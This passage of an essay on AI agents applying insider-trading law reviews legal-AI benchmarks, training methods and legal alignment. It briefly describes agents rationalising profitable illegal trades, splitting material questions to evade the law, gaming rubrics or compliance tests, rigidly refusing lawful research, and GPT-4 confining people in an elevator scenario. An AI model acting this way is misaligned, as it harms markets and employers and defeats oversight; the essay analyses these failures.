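Other researchers have had less success with automatic grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models' answers averaged 72 percent for factual correctness and less than 40 percent for legal reasoning, a gap similar to the one in MSLR. Another model also graded the answers, and its grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. Unlike in MSLR, the humans noticed weak reasoning that the grading model had not marked down in the same way.

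Yu and colleagues also found that an expert's outline could make a model perform worse. They told the models to reason in a fixed order: how the inside information arose, whether the trader knew it, what the trader did, the illegal gains, the applicable law and the penalty. The outline raised GPT-4o's recall from 66.1 to 71.8 percent but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 65.8 to 58.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1's logic score also fell, from 94.8 to 62.7. Several other models trained to reason at length before answering also got worse. Experts who read the outputs found misapplied provisions and invented content. The models generally did better when the researchers asked them to write their own outline first.

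The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the scores are little evidence of what current models can do, and outlines may no longer do harm. But the five-step mosaic procedure is the same sort of outline, so a firm should check that it improves its agent's verdicts before relying on it. The content of an outline matters too. The experts' version goes from inside information to illegal gains to a penalty, with no obvious point at which a model could conclude that the trade was lawful.

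The same problem probably affects MSLR as a whole. Its cases come from official decisions, which usually end in a penalty, so it presumably includes few traders who were cleared. A model that found everyone liable might lose few points. MSLR is the closest of these tests to the mosaic theory in subject, but it could hardly detect an agent that treats lawful research as a crime.

### What ordinary people consider reasonable

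In the United States, juries often decide what a reasonable investor would consider important, so it matters whether models share ordinary people's sense of what is reasonable. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 26 models and 500 people. Each answer was a number, such as the hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home for repairs, or the weeks a construction project may run late. About half the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. The researchers asked every model each question 20 times.

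The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers. But the spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models agreed with each other much more than people did. On the landlord question, nearly every model answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a standard as a rule.

They also found that the models tended to favor governments and companies. For example, the median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the models' median was 90 days. The median person thought a carmaker should spend 15 percent of its profits on extra safety features, while the models' median was 5 percent.

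Some of these differences from lay opinion may reflect legal knowledge more than bias. Federal immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and some states set 24 hours as the normal notice landlords must give. The models may have recalled those figures, which few of the people surveyed would have known. Legal knowledge doesn't explain the difference on safety spending, for which no such figure exists.

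The questions also contained almost no facts, omitting details such as whether the tenant was ill or a pipe had burst. The researchers told the models to answer with a number and no reasoning. A single default answer is sensible under those conditions. The study therefore shows that models from 2024 and 2025 shared a strong default, but not whether they would have abandoned it when the facts required.

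Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments on lay judgment with language models in place of people, varying the facts between versions of each story and collecting nearly 10,000 decisions. Each decision came from a fresh session in which the model saw only one version, because seeing two side by side could reveal what was being tested and lead the model to adjust its answers to fit.

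The models reproduced several patterns in human judgment that conflict with legal textbooks. When judging whether someone had been careless, they gave more weight to what others usually do than to the costs and benefits of a precaution. Like ordinary consumers, they judged hidden contract fees to be more enforceable than fair. They also judged that a lie about the essential nature of a transaction undermined consent more than a lie about something more important to the person deceived. These results make it less likely that the models were just reciting doctrine.

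But Arbel found that the models were better at identifying which factors matter than at judging how much each one matters. They exaggerated some effects and understated others. This is a serious weakness for judging materiality, which is largely a question of degree. Agents in Harris's benchmark similarly recognized new information more reliably than they judged its importance.

### Models compared with judges

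Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal in a fictional war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent, while law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o act more like a human judge, but none worked, and they called the model a formalist.

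Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, is about which state's law applies when a passenger is hurt in a car accident. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, it compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges and varied how sympathetic the passenger and driver were, where the accident happened, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. GPT-5 was right every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, as Posner explained in an April 2026 lecture summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

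A perfect score is easy to interpret when the law is a rule. It is harder to interpret under a standard, because a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using the discretion the standard allows rather than making a mistake. GPT-5's score under the standard shows that it reached the conclusion the researchers expected from the doctrine. The score would be better evidence of judgment if the facts had been close enough for competent lawyers to disagree.

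Posner sees the models' consistency as a possible weakness. He pointed out that students also apply the law rigidly, and few people would want students as judges. He argued that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which often leaves out what moved the judge. For a compliance agent, though, the official story may be the right one to follow. An analyst's likability has no bearing on whether a sales figure is material, and a judge swayed by it would be wrong. The word "formalist" covers both an agent that ignores irrelevant facts and one that ignores relevant ones. The rigid judgments in *JusticeAxis* leave out legally relevant circumstances, such as culpability, whereas sympathy was arguably not legally relevant in the war crimes appeal.

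Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between legal rules and fairness. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People weighed the rule against the fairness of the result. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed little. The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, or when told to consider sympathy, but they remained far more rigid than people.

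An agent that applies the mosaic theory faces a different task. The law itself requires the agent to weigh the circumstances, so it doesn't have to choose between following the standard and being fair. The experiments therefore do not show that a model told to follow the law would ignore the size of the clothing chain or the seniority of the person who mentioned the coat. They do suggest that one phrase in the instructions can change how a model decides, so a firm that tells its agent to "apply the law strictly" might get a more rigid agent than it wanted.

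Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a similar result for criminal sentences. Every model came closer to the judges' average sentence, which the study used as its benchmark, than the judges did. The study interprets this as greater accuracy, but the benchmark favors middling answers. If five judges impose two, three, four, five and six years, the average is four years, and the judges miss it by 1.2 years on average. A program that gave four years in every case would match that average exactly without considering the facts. To show judgment, a model's sentences would also have to vary with the facts as much as the judges' average does.

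Models can also be more lenient than people. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, they returned guilty verdicts 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people. They also assigned a higher probability of guilt when the alleged victim had reported the crime sooner, which made almost no difference to the human jurors. Models may lean one way in sentencing and the other way in deciding guilt, so a firm cannot assume that a model that looks strict on one legal task will be strict about insider trading.

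### The pull of the usual answer

In most of these studies, nobody knows the correct answer for certain. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, avoided this problem by hiding a term from real contracts and asking people and models to identify it. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, while practicing lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and the models 88 percent.

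The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, accuracy fell to about 60 percent, still better than any group of people. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The wording did affect the predictions, which shifted toward the other party when the researchers rewrote a contract to favor that party.

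This may help explain why the commercial models in *JusticeAxis* tended to return the default outcome when they were wrong. A model that has read a huge number of legal texts knows a lot about what usually happens. Relying on that knowledge works in most cases but leads to errors in unusual ones. An agent that reviews vendor licenses could likewise be right about hundreds of standard agreements and misread the one with an odd restriction on trading. The comparison isn't exact, because such an agent can read the restriction, while Arbel and Hoffman's models had to guess a missing term. But all 14 of Harris's agents misjudged the change from "around 20%" to "up to 20%" even though they could read the wording.

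The usual answer can also hide a real disagreement over how to read a standard. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the well-known question of whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park. A model that simply answers the question has chosen one reading, while appearing to report a fact about the language. Readers may not notice, because the answers are often very good. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) report that law professors favored the AI's answers over those of their colleagues. A firm's compliance officer would probably find such an answer persuasive too, including when another reading of the standard was equally defensible.

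Asking a second model can reveal some of these disagreements. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner found that models differ so much on whether a party may break a contract and pay damages that he calls the choice of model "an exercise of legal judgment". Arbel and Hoffman also cite the law professor Jonathan Choi, who argues that a single model's legal judgments can change with the phrasing of the prompt. Yet nearly all of the 26 models in the reasonableness study gave landlords the same 24 hours. A second model is therefore a useful check where developers have trained different views into their systems, but it is unlikely to reveal a default that all the models have learned.

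### Which failures matter for the mosaic theory

These studies measure different things, so an agent could do well on one and badly on another. *JusticeAxis* compares models with court decisions, MSLR compares them with the reasoning steps in official decisions, and the reasonableness studies compare them with lay opinion. For the mosaic theory, agreement with court outcomes matters most because courts ultimately decide liability. But a firm that wants to check an agent's verdict before trading also needs the reasoning. Lay opinion matters mainly because of juries. It matters less than in an ordinary negligence case because the reasonable investor is supposed to know the information already available to the market. None of the studies had a model decide a mosaic case under US law.

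Ungrounded discretion is the more dangerous failure for a firm that trades. An agent can easily find a plausible reason to use a leaked figure, such as that the position is small, that the research already pointed the same way, or that competitors surely know the figure too. The last reason might matter if it were true and the news had reached the market, but the first two don't make the trade lawful. Commercial models made few errors of this kind in *JusticeAxis*, which is encouraging. But the models had nothing to gain from a bad argument in those cases, whereas an agent with a profit target could use one to justify a profitable trade.

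An agent that applies the standard rigidly usually deprives the firm of research instead of exposing it to prosecution. If it reads "nonpublic" as "forbidden", it would exclude Larkfield's card data and the suppliers' remarks, leaving only the satellite counts, which were a single standard error from the company's guidance. The mistake would not show up in the firm's trading record.

Applying a standard rigidly can also lead to a violation. This is easy to overlook because the rigid judgments in criminal cases suggest that rigidity makes a model severe. An agent that tests each fact only by itself would approve every answer from an executive who reveals the quarter's sales region by region. An agent could also miss a violation by relying on a 5 percent cutoff for accounting errors, or on a vendor's license that permits investment use when the firm has reason to suspect that the vendor misused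 its clients' data.

The models' consistency makes either failure more harmful. Suppose 20 analysts each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing a certain kind of supplier remark. On average, two will make the mistake, and the firm has a good chance of noticing that the other 18 disagree. If the firm uses one model at all 20 desks and that model has the wrong default, the model may clear the remark all 20 times, and nobody will see a disagreement.

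Of the two conversations in *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers*, on July 10 and July 17, only the second contained a material tip. Testing agents on both would expose both excessive rigidity and excessive discretion. A rigid agent might forbid trading after either conversation because both were private talks with the company. An agent with too much discretion might allow trading after both because questioning executives is an analyst's job. Each would be right about one conversation, so a test that used only one of them could give a perfect score to an agent that can't apply the standard correctly. The opinion may also be in a model's training data, so the names and details would have to change before the model's answers could count as evidence of judgment.

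## Ways to give an agent the standard

A firm that wants an agent to apply the mosaic theory can turn the standard into rules, explain it in words, give the agent decided cases, or choose a model whose developers trained it to apply standards.

| Method | What goes in | What the agent does with it | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Restricted lists, cutoffs, flat prohibitions | Checks each fact or order against them | Situations the rule's author did not foresee |
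| Words | The standard, its purpose and ways of reading it | Interprets the text in each case | Plausible readings that differ, or agree and are wrong |
| Cases | Past decisions with their facts and reasons | Compares the new facts with the old ones | Misleading resemblances and a one-sided collection |
| Training | Policy texts and graded examples | Relies on what its weights have absorbed | Errors that are hard to find and slow to correct |

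### Turning the standard into rules

A restricted list names the companies whose shares a firm may not trade. Ordinary software can check every order against the list and block a purchase regardless of what the model has concluded. But someone first has to recognize that a fact is material and add the company to the list. When the friend on the research team saves the leaked Larkfield sales figure in the agent's folder, Larkfield is not on the list, so the software won't block a purchase until someone notices the figure and adds the company.

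*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two kinds of law. Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers must work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people deciding how to act, and judges reviewing those decisions, must each work out what the standard requires. People are also more likely to comply with the law when it is cheap to find out beforehand what it requires.

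The choice therefore depends partly on how often the question comes up. Suppose lawyers need 200 hours to write a detailed rule about suppliers' remarks, which an analyst can then apply in one minute. Stating the standard takes them only 10 hours, but applying it takes the analyst 30 minutes each time. The rule saves 29 minutes per remark, which makes up for the extra 190 hours after about 390 remarks. An agent that reads 5,000 fragments a night would reach that number on its first night. However, if a model can apply the standard to each fragment for a few cents, most of the saving disappears. The firm then has to compare how many mistakes each approach produces and how easily a person can find them.

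Machines also make detailed rules easier to write. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that machines would remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalog of simple commands called micro-directives, one for every possible situation. Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, quotes their example of a dashboard that sets a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years of experience on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. The command is as clear as a rule and, Casey and Niblett argue, as well fitted to the circumstances as a standard.

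The prediction is more convincing for traffic than for insider trading. A legislature can tell a machine to balance accidents against travel time, and both can be measured. Congress has never defined insider trading, and there is no agreement on how much research is worth giving up to protect confidences. To tell an analyst which suppliers' remarks are usable, the machine would have to decide whether each remark was material. It would then be applying the standard itself, and the judgment would be just as hard.

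Endicott and Yeung (2021) object on principle that unrestrained personalization of law by computers is incompatible with the agency that the state owes to individuals and to itself. Casey and Niblett themselves describe a dystopian version, which Eliot also quotes, in which medical equipment switches itself off when surgery would be negligent. Endicott and Yeung's objection has little force when a firm blocks its own software from placing an order.

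Even a simple rule can be hard to turn into code. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote code to enforce ordinary speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets.

In the Larkfield example, the strictest rule, "treat every nonpublic fact as forbidden", leaves the agent with only the satellite counts. If sales had grown by 2 percent, chance would produce an estimate as high as the one from the counts about once in six tries, compared with once in 80 for the combined estimate from all three sources. The agent would probably drop a lawful and well-supported trade.

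A looser rule might permit any nonpublic fact that changes the growth forecast by less than 0.25 percentage points. Adding the suppliers' remarks to the other two sources raises the forecast by 0.33 points, from 6.64 to 6.97 percent, so the rule would forbid the remarks even though they are harmless. Adding the leaked figure then lowers the forecast by 0.17 points, to 6.80 percent, so the rule would permit the leak.

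The leak matters because it removes nearly all the uncertainty, so the rule's author might forbid any fact that cuts the standard error by more than 90 percent, which would block the leak. But suppose an executive reveals exact sales for ten equally large regions, one at a time, and the regions vary independently. The first figure cuts the standard error by about 5 percent and the ninth by about 29 percent, so the rule would block only the tenth, after the first nine had removed more than two-thirds of the uncertainty. The author can add clauses for series of disclosures and for other problems, but has to think of each problem in advance.

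Rules work well for questions that lawmakers or the firm have already settled, such as whether a press release has gone out or a cooling-off period has ended.

### Stating the standard and how to read it

The firm can instead give the agent the standard in words. "Do not trade on material nonpublic information" leaves the agent to work out most of what the standard requires. A fuller text would add the purpose, which is to reward research without letting anyone exploit a confidence, and some methods of interpretation. Suppose one clause of the card vendor's license permits "investment research" and another forbids "commercial exploitation" of the data. Trading is commercial, so an agent that reads the clauses separately could conclude that the license allows the use or that it forbids it. Under the legal maxim that a specific provision prevails over a general one, the permission for investment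 research probably governs.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) show what can happen without such methods. They told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. In the scenario, the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know this insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out because holding them longer might do more harm than good. GPT-4 was applying the same law both times, but had to decide for itself how to weigh one harm against another.

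They then measured how often models disagree about the same text. Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families read real conversations between users and a chatbot and answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply complied with a given principle. The 56 principles came from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude, a list of statements about how the model should respond. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", that happened in more than 85 percent.

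They measure disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges answers yes, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. A panel of five that splits four to one scores 0.72, and one that splits three to two scores 0.97.

The researchers took the five principles with the most disagreement and told every judge to use the same method of interpretation, testing 12 methods on 5,000 conversations. One method was to read the principle narrowly, by its text, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. The other ten were adapted from canons of construction, the maxims judges use to read statutes. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges received no method. How much a method helped depended on the principle. Many methods reduced disagreement about "minimize assumptions about the user", but only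 a few reduced it for the principle about humanity's benefit.

Without instructions, the models usually leaned toward broad readings, which are not necessarily cautious. A broad reading of "material" would forbid more trades, but a broad reading of the permission in a data license would allow more. A firm that tells its agent only to "interpret the policy broadly" could therefore make it stricter about one document and more lenient about another.

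He and colleagues also tried rewriting the principles. One model read conversations that had divided the judges and proposed ten new wordings. A second model judged a set of such conversations under each wording, using each of the 12 methods, and the system kept the wording with the lowest average entropy. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping when the improvement fell below 0.01. In another version, the researchers trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score combined agreement among the 12 readings with closeness to the original wording.

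On 5,000 new conversations, the average entropy of five principles fell sharply, from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10. One revision is clearer because it requires less of a response, which may explain part of the drop. The original principle required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revision required only that it not "promote or condone" them. A recipe for banana bread neither opposes torture nor condones it, so judges could disagree about whether it met the original requirement, but it plainly meets the revised one.

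Seven people compared the selected revisions with the originals, and most saw no substantial change in meaning. But the experiment had no correct answers to check against, so it measured consistency, not accuracy. If a firm rewrote the mosaic theory only to remove disagreement, it could easily end up with "treat every nonpublic fact as forbidden", which nearly all judges would agree on. He et al. accept that their method does not guarantee that a revision matches what the rule's author intended, and that lawmakers sometimes have good reasons to value ambiguity.

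Their results may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for eliminating them. In a side test with one model, three or four methods of interpretation accounted for most of the disagreement among all 12. An agent could judge each doubtful fact under a narrow and a broad reading and escalate if the answers differ. This would catch the ambiguous license, but an agent that overlooks a fact will overlook it under every reading, so this method would not help with the change from "around 20%" to "up to 20%" that all of Harris's agents misjudged.

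### Supplying decided cases

Judges and lawyers learn much of what a standard means from earlier decisions, and an agent can use them too. The firm supplies a collection of cases with their facts, outcomes and reasons, and the agent looks for those with facts closest to its own case. For example, an agent can probably learn more about materiality from the two conversations in *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers* than from a definition.

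Tu and colleagues built JusticeAgent to apply lessons of this kind to the criminal cases in their benchmark. It surrounds an unchanged open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a procedure that separates finding the facts from judging them:

1. The system starts from the statutes that might apply and draws a graph of the elements of the offense. Links show which findings depend on others, as a charge may depend on how serious an injury was.
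2. A coordinating agent gives each element to a separate agent, which can transcribe recordings, examine video frames and search the record. That agent returns a finding with the evidence for it, or reports that the element is unestablished. It may assert only what a tool's output or an attributed fact supports.
3. When no element is still open, a judge agent receives the findings, the law and a set of "contextual skills", which are lessons about what courts have done in comparable circumstances. The system selects these by jurisdiction, type of offense and seriousness.
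4. The judge agent reasons from the statute through the facts to a conclusion and cites a finding for every element. If it relies on anything else, it has to rewrite the judgment.

The system extracts the skills from records of its own earlier runs. Each time it uses a skill, a separate checker decides whether that step was sound without seeing how the final judgment scored, so a skill gets no credit for a lucky outcome. The system uses these checks to estimate a range for the skill's true reliability. It keeps the skill if the whole range is above a set threshold, revises or deletes it if the whole range is below, and waits for more evidence if the threshold lies inside the range.

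Suppose the threshold is 80 percent, the system initially treats every level of reliability as equally likely, and the bottom of the range is the value that the true reliability exceeds with 95 percent probability. After three successes in three uses, the bottom of the range is only 47 percent. A skill with a perfect record would need 13 uses to pass, whereas a person would probably adopt a shortcut after seeing it work three times.

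JusticeAgent came closest to the court's judgment in 109 of the 128 test cases (85.2 percent), compared with 70 (54.7 percent) for the same model alone. Asking the model to reason from statute to facts to conclusion, a method from earlier research, raised its total to 87, so almost half of the gain requires no elaborate system. A rival system that also assigns one agent to each element reached 105, and the four-case difference could easily be chance.

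The researchers then removed one part at a time. Average accuracy in the table is the mean of the scores for the exact charge, the type of charge, the way the case ended and the exact sentence. The numbers of misses are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Average accuracy | Rigid misses | Ungrounded misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 48.8% | 19 | 39 |
| Full JusticeAgent | 80.9% | 12 | 7 |
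| Without the graph of elements | 70.7% | 11 | 17 |
| Without the fixed form of reasoning | 71.9% | 13 | 14 |
| Without contextual skills | 76.4% | 14 | 9 |
| Without updating the skills | 77.5% | 10 | 12 |

The graph of elements and the fixed form of reasoning matter about twice as much as the lessons from past cases. Without the graph, the model relied more often on grounds the law does not support. Removing the contextual skills raised both kinds of error by two, which hardly supports Tu and colleagues' conclusion that it pushes errors toward the statute's default outcome. Every version, including the model alone, received comparable precedents for each case, so the experiment does not show how well a model would do without them.

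More legal research did not necessarily lead to more balanced judgments. A rival system built around searching for law made only two ungrounded errors, but it made 23 rigid ones, more than the bare model did. An agent that keeps looking up insider trading rules could likewise get better at citing prohibitions but not at recognizing permitted research.

The procedure transfers fairly naturally to the mosaic theory. One agent could check whether a fact is public, another whether it is material, and a third how the firm obtained it and on what terms. The "unestablished" label would be especially useful. In the Corran example, an agent told to find the source of the phrase "supply chain sources" would have found nothing, and could have escalated instead of assuming the remark was trade gossip.

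The lessons are harder to transfer because someone would have to check each use of a lesson such as "one store's sales say little about a large chain". If that lesson needed 13 checks for each combination of five industries and four types of source, it alone would require 260. JusticeAgent reduces this work by using a skill's record in other settings when there is little evidence for it in one. It also splits a skill that works in one jurisdiction but not in another, which would matter for Larkfield's card data because they are easier to use lawfully in the United States than in Europe.

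Published cases are also a one-sided sample, like the Chinese decisions in MSLR, because nobody sues over a remark that plainly did not matter. Decisions can become outdated. An agent that relied on *Bausch & Lomb*, for example, could miss the stricter treatment of earnings under Regulation FD. Courts can also contradict each other, as the Second and Ninth Circuits did over possession and use. An agent that retrieves only the most similar case may not find a later rule or an opposing decision.

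### Training the model

The first three methods add something to the agent's context or software. The fourth changes the model's weights, so the model has some understanding of the standard in every task.

In January 2023, it was still unclear whether language models could recognize a legal standard. Nay tested them on fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone entrusted with another person's affairs, such as a financial adviser, to act in that person's interest. The test used thousands of labels drawn from US court opinions. OpenAI's latest model at the time answered 78 percent correctly, its previous release 73 percent, and a model from 2020 only 27 percent, which is worse than guessing. Nay also proposed using such data to train models by reinforcement learning.

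Nay's argument for standards starts with an imaginary AI adviser whose client asks it to maximize her wealth at retirement. It chooses an extremely risky strategy because that has the highest expected return. The designers then tell it to maximize the chance of a comfortable minimum, and it makes her rich on paper, but in assets she cannot sell without destroying their price. Each instruction captures only part of what she wants, and no list of instructions can cover every situation. Telling the adviser to act as her fiduciary instead brings in centuries of decisions about what a trusted adviser may do.

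This is a good argument for using a standard, but the test supports it only weakly, because a model can recognize a breach of duty in a court opinion and still commit one as an adviser. The scores are also now mainly of historical interest. Nay has a commercial interest in the subject as the founder of Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for regulatory compliance.

In 2022, Anthropic described a more general method of training on principles, called Constitutional AI. As He and colleagues explain it, a model drafts a response to a request, criticizes the draft in light of a randomly chosen principle, and revises it. The developers train a new model on the revisions. That model then produces pairs of responses, a model judges which response in each pair better fits a principle, and reinforcement learning trains the new model to produce responses like the preferred ones. He and colleagues point out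 that the procedure never explicitly checks whether the chosen principle applies to the situation. If the judging model interprets a principle inconsistently, the new model learns from those inconsistent judgments.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in late 2024. It teaches a model both the text of a policy and how to reason from it. A model answers requests with the relevant policy in its context and writes out how the policy applies. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out the poor answers. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train on the remaining answers, so that the model learns to recall the relevant passage and reason about it before answering. They follow this with reinforcement learning, using a grader that has the policy. OpenAI reported that the trained models resisted more attempts to trick them into harmful answers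 and refused fewer harmless requests. An agent applying the mosaic theory needs both improvements, because it can either allow a forbidden trade or reject lawful research. But OpenAI's policies concerned harmful requests to a chatbot, which are often easier to recognize than a material fact.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 that explains why it generally prefers judgment to rules. Rules cannot anticipate every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly may defeat their purpose. Anthropic also worries that a model taught a narrow rule may learn something broader from it. A model that must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that does not serve the person, may come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it works with. The constitution acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent,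 make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, for cases where a mistake would be catastrophic.

An investment firm could divide its own policy in the same way. It could forbid buying a company's shares once someone has identified a leak about the company, since a mistake would be serious and the rule is easy to check. It would rely on judgment for suppliers' remarks and noisy data, because a flat rule would prohibit the research that the mosaic theory protects. Anthropic's concern about side effects also applies, though nobody has tested it on this subject. A model that learns to reject every nonpublic fact might learn that avoiding blame matters more than answering correctly.

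Developers can also train a model by grading its answers against a rubric. Experts list what a good answer to a particular case should contain. The model writes several answers to that case, a person or another model scores each one against the list, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. For the Larkfield leak, a rubric might give three points for recognizing that the figure is material, two for noticing the employee's breach of duty, and three for escalating, and might subtract five for recommending a purchase.

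Training on graded cases works only if the cases are balanced. Suppose 90 of 100 training cases contain a forbidden fact, and an answer passes if it escalates exactly when it should. A model that always escalates passes 90 percent of the cases without reading any of them. If each case with a forbidden fact is matched with one in which the company published the same figure the evening before, always escalating passes only half. The model may also learn to write whatever the grader rewards. If a rubric awards points for each relevant consideration, an answer can score well by mentioning every possible consideration without weighing any of them. A rubric for the mosaic theory should therefore award most of its points for the decision and the fact it depends on.

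Training has practical drawbacks too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) notes that ways of building law into AI systems differ in cost and in how quickly developers can update them. Only a few people inside AI companies can change how the leading proprietary models are trained. If the Ninth Circuit rules on shadow trading, a fund can rewrite its agent's instructions that afternoon, but it may wait months for a model trained on the decision. The fund also cannot read the model's weights to see what it has learned about materiality, so it can only test the model on cases.

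### Law as a guide to AI behavior

Most of these methods can convey any set of principles, so someone still has to decide which principles an AI system should follow. Kolt and colleagues argue that developers have neglected the law. The field they call legal alignment would use law as a source of rules for AI systems to obey, a source of methods for interpreting instructions, and a model for relationships of trust. The last of these includes agency law, under which someone acting on another's behalf sometimes has to stop and ask for clarification, much as an AI agent does when it escalates a doubtful fact.

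A related proposal, law-following AI, calls for agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes the case for it. An agent that reliably does what its user wants is still dangerous if the user means harm or does not care about other people. Developers could give the agent moral limits that no user can override, but they would then have to choose the morality. Democratically enacted law is a more legitimate source of limits. It also comes from a small set of recognized texts, is usually more precise than moral principles, and has procedures for settling disputes about its meaning. The two proposals are not independent, since Cullen O'Keefe, who introduced law-following AI with colleagues, also co-wrote *Legal Alignment*.

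Kolt and colleagues add that the law has grown out of real disputes, so it contains far more detail than a company's list of principles, and that it changes through public procedures. They criticize the lack of public input into choices like Anthropic's decision to borrow from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service for its first constitution. They present the law as a minimum, to which developers and users can add other requirements.

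Kolt and colleagues use insider trading as an example of conduct that a legally aligned system would avoid, but it is a difficult example for some of their arguments. No statute contains the mosaic theory, so an agent has to assemble it from judicial opinions, SEC releases and professional guidance. The law has a procedure for deciding whether the government must prove that a trader used the information, but that question has been open since the 1990s, and an agent needs an answer before the market opens. Kolt and colleagues answer the general objection that law is ambiguous by saying that all instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, including the ones developers write now, and that the law at least has established tools for dealing with ambiguity. They are right, but this means an agent following the law will still need to escalate unclear cases.

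The law can also be too lenient. The investor who overhears merger talk on a train may be free to trade under US law but not under the CFA Institute's standard. A firm that treats the law as a minimum can add the stricter standard. Kolt and colleagues also warn that lawmakers wrote most laws with human limits in mind, so conduct that is harmless when people do it may be harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. The agent that averages casual remarks from 1,000 store managers is an example, because no human analyst could do that routinely.

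In other situations the law may be too strict. Legal systems excuse some violations, such as those committed in an emergency, and people have sometimes been right to disobey. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system should not carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure about laws that are merely unfair, because a system that chooses which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of the law. This dilemma is serious for AI systems that governments use. It hardly affects the mosaic theory, because a fund that passes up a lawful trade out of caution loses money but does no injustice.

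A closer problem for a trading firm is an agent that obeys the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. An agent that has learned it may ask about immaterial facts could split one material question into 20 immaterial ones and send them to a company's investor relations office. Kolt and colleagues suggest teaching systems to accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, not just a set of penalties to avoid. They do not yet know how to do this reliably. They also expect developers to train for whatever tests of legal compliance exist, which could produce systems that break the law in ways the tests miss.

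Some workshop participants were optimistic that liability could give private firms adequate incentives to control their agents, for example by making a firm pay for harm its agents cause, as it often does for its employees. Others were more skeptical, because insurers will bear much of that cost. Liability then improves safety only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help reduce it, and Lawfare reports that insurance seems not to have done this for cybersecurity. Few participants disputed that liability is weaker against governments, where immunities and public money protect the officials responsible.

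An investment fund is a private firm in a heavily policed industry, so it has stronger incentives than most firms to obey the law. But its agent could still carry out an innocent instruction by illegal means, which is what law-following AI is meant to prevent. The portfolio manager in the Corran example had asked only for shares that were likely to fall. An agent that declined to use the note until someone had established its source would have prevented the trade, whereas holding someone liable could only have assigned blame afterward.

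## Agents that know the standard and break it

An agent can make a forbidden trade because it misjudged the law, which is a lack of competence, or because it judged correctly and traded anyway, which is a lack of compliance. It can also engage in motivated reasoning, in which its legal conclusion shifts toward whatever serves its goal. The firm's trading record looks the same in all three cases.

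### Apollo's trading agent

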